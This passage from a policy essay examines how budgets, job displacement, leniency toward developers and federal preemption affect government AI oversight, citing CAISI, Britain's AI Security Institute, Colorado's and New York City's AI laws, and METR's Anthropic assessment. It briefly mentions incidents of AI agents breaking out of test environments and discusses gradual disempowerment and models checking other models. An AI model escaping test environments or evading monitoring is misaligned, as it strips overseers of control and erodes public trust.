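| New York attorney general and Department of Financial Services | A new office in the department | From January 2027, penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers. A company with €50 billion in revenue could face a fine of €1.5 billion, many times the annual budget of any agency that tests models. But the EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little record of how the EU uses it.

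### Priorities, pay and expertise

An agency's budget is a share of what the government spends:

agency budget = total public spending × agency's share

If total spending fell by 10 percent and CAISI kept its share, it would lose $1 million. A change in its share could affect its budget far more. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million, counting a temporary loan, and reports that the White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that a basic version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has assigned it would cost $84 million. FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

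IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its budget on it as Britain spends on its equivalent. Using all British public spending and about $7 trillion in US federal spending gives roughly $400 million, so IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget. Either figure is at least 40 times what Congress provides now, and revenue does not explain the difference.

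Even with funding, governments cannot acquire expertise immediately. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee, near the top of the normal federal scale, and a full cost of about $350,000. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. Senior researchers would need salaries above the normal scale, which require special hiring authority. Low pay makes hiring harder but not impossible. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has recruited well despite paying less than companies do.

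CAISI's bigger problem in 2026 was instability. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the Commerce Department's first choice of director, Collin Burns, was still completing the hiring process when the department picked someone else, who resigned after about three months. By November the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. None of this was a budget cut, so a government can lose expert staff even when its revenue is healthy.

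### More urgent spending

First, job losses might weaken oversight by creating needs that are more pressing. In the Depression, for example, Detroit's relief costs soared and the city dismissed employees. But governments do not always put relief first. In places hit by Chinese imports, welfare spending suffered more than spending on public safety.

Governments cut oversight in 2025 and 2026, but not to pay for the unemployed. In February 2025, Fortune reported fears of layoffs at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. President Trump's proposed 2027 budget would cut funding for cybersecurity, standards and tax enforcement while increasing it for AI, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the federal cybersecurity agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and that the proposal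 would cut its funding by $707 million. The White House said it wanted the agency to return to its core mission and accused it of focusing on censorship.

Britain has so far spent more on both oversight and jobs. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £10 million a year to study how AI will change employment (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, so the annual increase is unknown.

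The evidence here is weak, because no country has yet had large AI-driven job losses. If they come, specialist AI agencies may be safer from budget cuts than the general-purpose offices that also oversee AI. US states must balance their budgets, and an attorney general's lawyers handle consumer fraud, pensions and pollution as well as AI. A state that cuts that office by 10 percent in a recession might lose its only lawyer who understands AI without deciding to stop enforcing its AI law.

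Cutting tax enforcement is also risky because a government that has to replace lost wage taxes will need skilled officials to collect the new ones.

### Leniency toward valuable companies

Regulators took fewer actions against steel plants that employed more of the local workforce. AI developers employ relatively few people, so a government would have other reasons to be lenient with them, such as tax revenue, economic growth or access to their products.

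In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent testing of AI models before release and warned that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring such tests. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to models that companies develop in the United States and China, and that it needs those models to defend itself (Business Quarter).

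Reynolds's argument resembles the one officials made in steel towns, but the feared loss is a technology instead of a mill. The risk is real because Britain buys most of its AI from abroad. But the EU already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the leading American developers still sell there. Companies might be more willing to leave Britain's smaller market, which is a reason to copy requirements they already meet elsewhere rather than have none.

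Other policies lean toward leniency. The British government plans to strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The government's *Regulating for Growth Bill* would let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). Its plans for the year included no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The US vice president said in September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

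In 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models over concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. KQ2 attributes this drastic step to the lack of any regular oversight system. An agency with ordinary regulatory powers might have ordered Anthropic to fix the safeguards by a certain date, which would have done less harm to the company and its customers.

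Governments made all these decisions while unemployment was low, so displacement did not cause them. Displacement could make leniency more tempting by shifting the tax base from many workers to a few companies, and California already has this problem in part. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is a small example of a government depending on AI companies. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute, but the same government must decide whether to regulate the two companies that may supply most of the lab's resources.

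### Authority moving to a higher government

Michigan took control of insolvent cities, and the federal government took over relief during the Depression. A more distant regulator can be firmer, as federal workplace inspectors were, but it can also be poorly informed, as the EPA was in Flint.

Authority over AI policy is moving from US states to the federal government, even though no state is insolvent. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. Job losses could make the threat of losing this money more effective, because a state with a deficit would find it harder to give up federal money to keep its AI law.

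In June 2026, members of both parties released a draft bill that would override some US state AI laws and authorize $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029, ten times its current appropriation, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Three weeks later, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

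There is a strong financial case for this exchange. The federal government can borrow during a downturn, and 50 attorneys general could not each hire a team able to test an advanced model. But if US states lost their powers and a later president neglected CAISI, nobody else could step in. Congress can also authorize $100 million and then appropriate much less.

CAISI's experience in 2026 shows why a second enforcer might matter. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money (ABC News). In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the center's public research on Chinese models and cited a Wall Street Journal report that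 the White House was reining it in. By August, Congress was asking why the publications had stopped. Flint had a similar concentration of power during its takeover.

Another country can also control a national government's access to AI models. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. The institute's budget had not changed, but its staff could not do the most important part of their work during that time.

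### Public consent

Flint's water crisis left many residents unwilling to believe official reassurances. If displaced workers came to distrust AI regulators in the same way, they might stop reporting problems or refuse to believe a regulator who says a system is safe. They would probably not break AI rules, since the rules mostly apply to companies.

Americans already seem to want stricter AI rules than they trust their government to enforce. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, only 44 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The surveys used different samples and questions, and neither measured how losing a job affects these views.

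The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is more concerned with public trust in AI. It argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments have damaged that trust. If the committee is right, weak oversight would also slow the growth that is supposed to fund support for displaced workers.

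### Colorado's delayed law

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis called a special session of the legislature because new federal tax cuts had created a shortfall of nearly $800 million in the state budget. Colorado bases its income tax on federal taxable income, so the state automatically lost revenue when Congress narrowed the definition.

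Polis put the AI law on the session's agenda too, citing its cost to businesses and to state and local government. Legislators tried to agree on a replacement, but negotiations between consumer advocates and technology companies broke down over whether the developer or the business using a system should be liable when it discriminates. Legislators moved the start date to June 30, 2026, and postponed the law again in 2026.

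The budget gap brought legislators back to the capitol and gave the law's opponents another argument, but delaying the law could hardly have helped close the gap. If enforcing and complying with the law had cost the government $5 million a year, delaying it would have covered less than 1 percent of the gap. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the law in 2024, more than a year before the shortfall. Concern about driving away technology companies explains the delays better, so Colorado is an example of leniency, not of an agency losing its funding to more urgent needs.

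The shortfall also came from a tax cut rather than from mass unemployment. The case is still a warning that a governor can use a budget emergency to reopen a law that has little to do with the budget, when legislators have only days to decide.

### New York City's unenforced law

New York City passed a law on hiring algorithms in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation.

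Few employers appear to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, since it applies only if the software largely replaces human judgment. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones breaking the law.

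The New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of its hiring software law in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

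Using existing resources better would have helped the city more than extra money. Directing calls to the right office costs almost nothing, and the auditors did much of their checking on public websites. The department lacked the technical knowledge to judge hiring software, but it did not ask the city's technology office, which had that knowledge. More money may still have helped somewhat, since a larger staff might have had time to look for violations instead of waiting for complaints.

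Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law because rejected applicants usually do not know that software made the decision. Widespread job loss would make the problem worse if many more people applied for each job and employers used more software to sort them.

### Dependence on developers for information

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, arguing that the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

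Governments need to know this rate of progress to plan safety tests and to estimate how soon workers might lose their jobs. Officials can read METR's conclusion in the assessment but cannot check how METR reached it.

The arrangement still worked better than relying on Anthropic's own account. METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, something the company might not have disclosed on its own. Days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it based this on expected rather than observed progress.

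Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and companies in other industries also keep secrets from the public. But a drug company must show its trial data to the regulator, even if competitors never see them. The EU AI Office can demand similar documents from AI developers, while the British and American agencies can only request them. Governments also need their own testers, because the EPA received false information in Flint despite its legal powers.

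According to IFP, the US government knows much less about AI than the companies developing it, because developers keep much of their knowledge secret and officials seldom get detailed briefings. The federal cybersecurity agency, which helps protect the country's infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, although the model was unusually good at finding security flaws.

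### Whether governments would still need their citizens

Two essays from 2025 argue that if governments no longer depend on people's work, they may have less reason to protect people's interests, including by regulating AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people have some control over governments beyond elections, because governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out decisions, and soldiers and police to enforce them. Any of these groups can strike, quit or refuse an order, so rulers have to keep enough of them satisfied. If AI takes over these functions, elections may continue, but governments will have less to fear from ignoring the results. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, if each company or agency replaces people with something cheaper.

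Kulveit and colleagues add that the process could reinforce itself. Companies that earn most of the income can spend more on lobbying and persuasion, and the policies they win may speed up the replacement of workers. A government that tried to slow the process would fear falling behind its rivals.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Many governments that rely on oil revenue invest little in education or health because they can fund themselves without a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies similar incentives, since a state funded by taxes on data centers would gain little by educating its citizens. They recommend spreading ownership and control of AI, and strengthening democratic institutions before workers lose their bargaining power.

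The comparison with oil has well-known problems. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy with generous public services, which Drago and Laine attribute to the strong institutions it already had. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied countries over more than a century and found that growing resource revenue did not generally make them more authoritarian. Others, notably Michael Ross, find that since about 1980 oil has helped autocrats stay in power. If institutions matter as much as the Norwegian case suggests, established democracies have a better chance of a similar outcome than most oil states had.

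Retirees are another counterexample. Most no longer work, and their pensions and health care take up more than a third of US government spending, yet politicians rarely dare to cut those programs, so votes can evidently protect people who produce little. But retirees also have working relatives who would otherwise have to support them, and they paid into the programs for decades. A 22-year-old who never finds a first job would have neither advantage.

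Michigan's takeovers of cities are a small test of what happens to places that contribute little revenue. The state mostly took over cities that relied heavily on its aid. This fits the essays' argument, but that reliance may only have been a sign of distress. Michigan also returned control to the cities within a few years.

Both essays are mainly about a world in which AI has replaced nearly all human work. Governments still depend on taxes on labor and still need millions of employees, so citizens' loss of leverage is a small risk in 2026. The essays are more persuasive in arguing that citizens would find it easiest to secure a share of AI income or strong oversight while governments still depend on them, before the need is obvious.

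### How oversight could grow stronger

Job losses might also increase demand for regulation. City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, expects displaced professionals to support politicians who promise to restrict automation. It regards this as a danger. One of its examples is California's No Robo Bosses Act, which would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers. The legislature passed the bill in 2025 with union support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

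Lawyers, analysts and software developers may be especially effective at demanding rules, because they are well organized, live near centers of government and know how regulation works. Steelworkers had reason to oppose enforcement that might close their mills, but workers replaced by AI have no such reason to protect the company that made it. The history of steel is therefore a poor guide on this point, except in places where AI developers and data centers provide the jobs or tax revenue.

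The new rules might not be the ones that safety agencies need. A law requiring a human to approve every dismissal would do nothing to detect a model that can help design a biological weapon. A long fight over jobs could leave legislators too little time for dull but important measures such as incident reporting. Alternatively, the fight could help those measures pass as part of a larger package, as often happens when voters want action against an industry.

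AI could also let a small agency do more. City Journal reports that Honolulu cut its backlog of building permits by 70 percent and its waiting times by a third after it introduced AI systems, and that Denver is halving the time some reviews take. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could save 35 percent of government labor costs. City Journal strongly favors adoption and does not say how much of Honolulu's improvement came from other changes, and the 35 percent is a potential saving, not a measured one. But much government work is checking documents against rules, which current models do well.

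New York's hiring law is a good candidate for AI-assisted enforcement. Wright and colleagues needed 155 people to search 391 employers' websites, and an AI system could repeat that search every week for very little money. The department that enforces the law would still have to decide to investigate, obtain evidence that employers do not publish, and defend its findings in court.

Agencies that test advanced models have a harder task because the models are becoming more numerous and harder to test. Suppose AI lets each tester do three times as much work. If developers release twice as many models and each needs twice as much testing, the workload quadruples, and an agency with the same staff falls behind. Developers can also use AI to prepare their evidence, so regulators may receive many more pages to check.

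An agency would probably also have to buy its best tools from the companies it oversees, which is a conflict of interest. It could reduce that conflict by using one developer's model to examine another's, or by running a downloaded, somewhat less capable model on its own computers. Either way, it would still need employees who can tell when the model doing the checking is wrong.
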